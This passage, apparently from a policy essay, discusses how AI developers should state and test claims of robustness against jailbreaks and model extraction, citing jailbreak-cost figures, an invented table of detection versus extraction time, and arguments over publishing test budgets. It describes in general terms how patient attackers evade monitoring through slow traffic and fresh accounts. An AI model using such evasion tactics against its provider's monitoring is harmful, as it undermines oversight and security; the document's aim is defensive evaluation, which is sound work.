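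A score can change for reasons unrelated to security. On one set of photographs, Liang and colleagues copied Microsoft's service with 83.98% fidelity and Amazon's with 63.53%. One reason they give is that Amazon sorts faces into eight emotions, while the other services and the photographs' own labels use seven. A provider that added an eighth emotion could therefore see the fidelity of copies fall without improving its protection. An update can also lower an old surrogate's fidelity to the new model without making the surrogate any less capable.

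The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) requires evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before they finish the final report. An AI developer could do something similar by running newly published attacks every month. This takes little work and would catch many outdated claims, but it can't replace a full retest, because it would miss any method that a competitor has found and kept secret.

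### Hours or dollars

AISI reports hours, but a claim could also give the attacker's cost in money. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, did this for jailbreaks. The research nonprofit built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the toolkit found no such jailbreak, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

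Dollar figures let readers compare very different attackers, and most readers can judge whether $58 is a lot. But dollar figures leave out skill. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Hours count the expert's work but leave out the computers' work. This omission matters more as attacks become automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

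Each team in the invented test had 120 hours of expert work and $20,000. With the experts' time valued at $150 an hour, the total budget was $38,000. If an attacker model could do the experts' work for $5 an hour, the same attack would cost $20,600. Someone who paid for queries with stolen cards would spend even less. Because a single total soon goes out of date, developers should publish the hours, queries, accounts and computation separately. They can add a dated dollar total, which readers can recalculate when prices change.

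### Detection time against extraction time

A provider could admit that attackers can extract useful answers but promise to catch them before they have enough for a good copy of the model. To check that, an outsider needs to compare how long detection takes with how long it takes to make a useful copy.

Suppose an attacker has 100 accounts and needs 10,000 useful answers, and half of all requests produce one. The detection times below are invented and assume that slower traffic takes longer to notice.

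| Requests per account per day | Time to collect 10,000 useful answers | Time to detection | Collected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.6 hours | 2 hours | 21% |
| 50 | 4 days | 3 days | 75% |
| 5 | 40 days | 60 days | Everything, 20 days earlier |

The provider catches the fast attacker easily and misses the patient one. A provider that tested only the fast attack could truthfully advertise detection within two hours, which is about as quick as Anthropic's reported bans. The choice of attack matters as much in other tests of monitoring. In November 2026, AISI published a case study titled *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*.

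Even a fast attacker who gets caught may eventually succeed by opening new accounts. Each account yields about 21 useful answers before the provider closes it, so the attacker needs about 480 accounts to finish. Instead of detection time, a provider would do better to publish how many useful answers an attacker gets per account before the ban, measured at several attack speeds. If the provider can link accounts to the organisation behind them, it should give the figure per organisation.

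Detection has a clear advantage over prevention because it can work against a method nobody has foreseen, provided the traffic looks unusual. It is a poor defence for a single secret, so if a system prompt contains a password, the provider should claim only prevention. Attackers who copy the model's function do so from ordinary useful answers. A provider can hardly prevent that without refusing customers, so it can more honestly claim detection.

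### Publishing the test budget

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping test budgets secret. If a company announces that its testers used 50 accounts for six weeks, an attacker may plan for 500 accounts and six months. A list of the techniques tested also reveals which ones the testers didn't try, and attackers can use a published detection threshold to work slowly enough to avoid being caught.

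The argument for disclosing a test's attack budget is that nobody can judge a robustness claim without it, and the companies that tested least gain most from leaving it out. Burglars can look up what a safe's TL-30 rating means, but the rating still helps buyers.

Evaluators have tried several compromises over what to publish. FAR.AI named the models and published the costs but held back some of its attacks. It also warned that a good result "is not a certificate of safety". The UK AI Security Institute published the hours for its comparison of two systems but didn't name the systems, which protects the companies but leaves customers unable to use the result.

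Developers have much stronger reasons to keep techniques and detection thresholds secret than to hide the size of the testing budget. A working technique saves an attacker weeks, and an attacker who knows a detection threshold knows exactly how to stay hidden. Knowing that the testers worked for 1,440 hours saves an attacker very little, since a serious competitor would plan to work longer than that. Developers should publish the budget, the success threshold and the result, and show the techniques and detection thresholds to an independent evaluator who can confirm that the attacks were worth trying.
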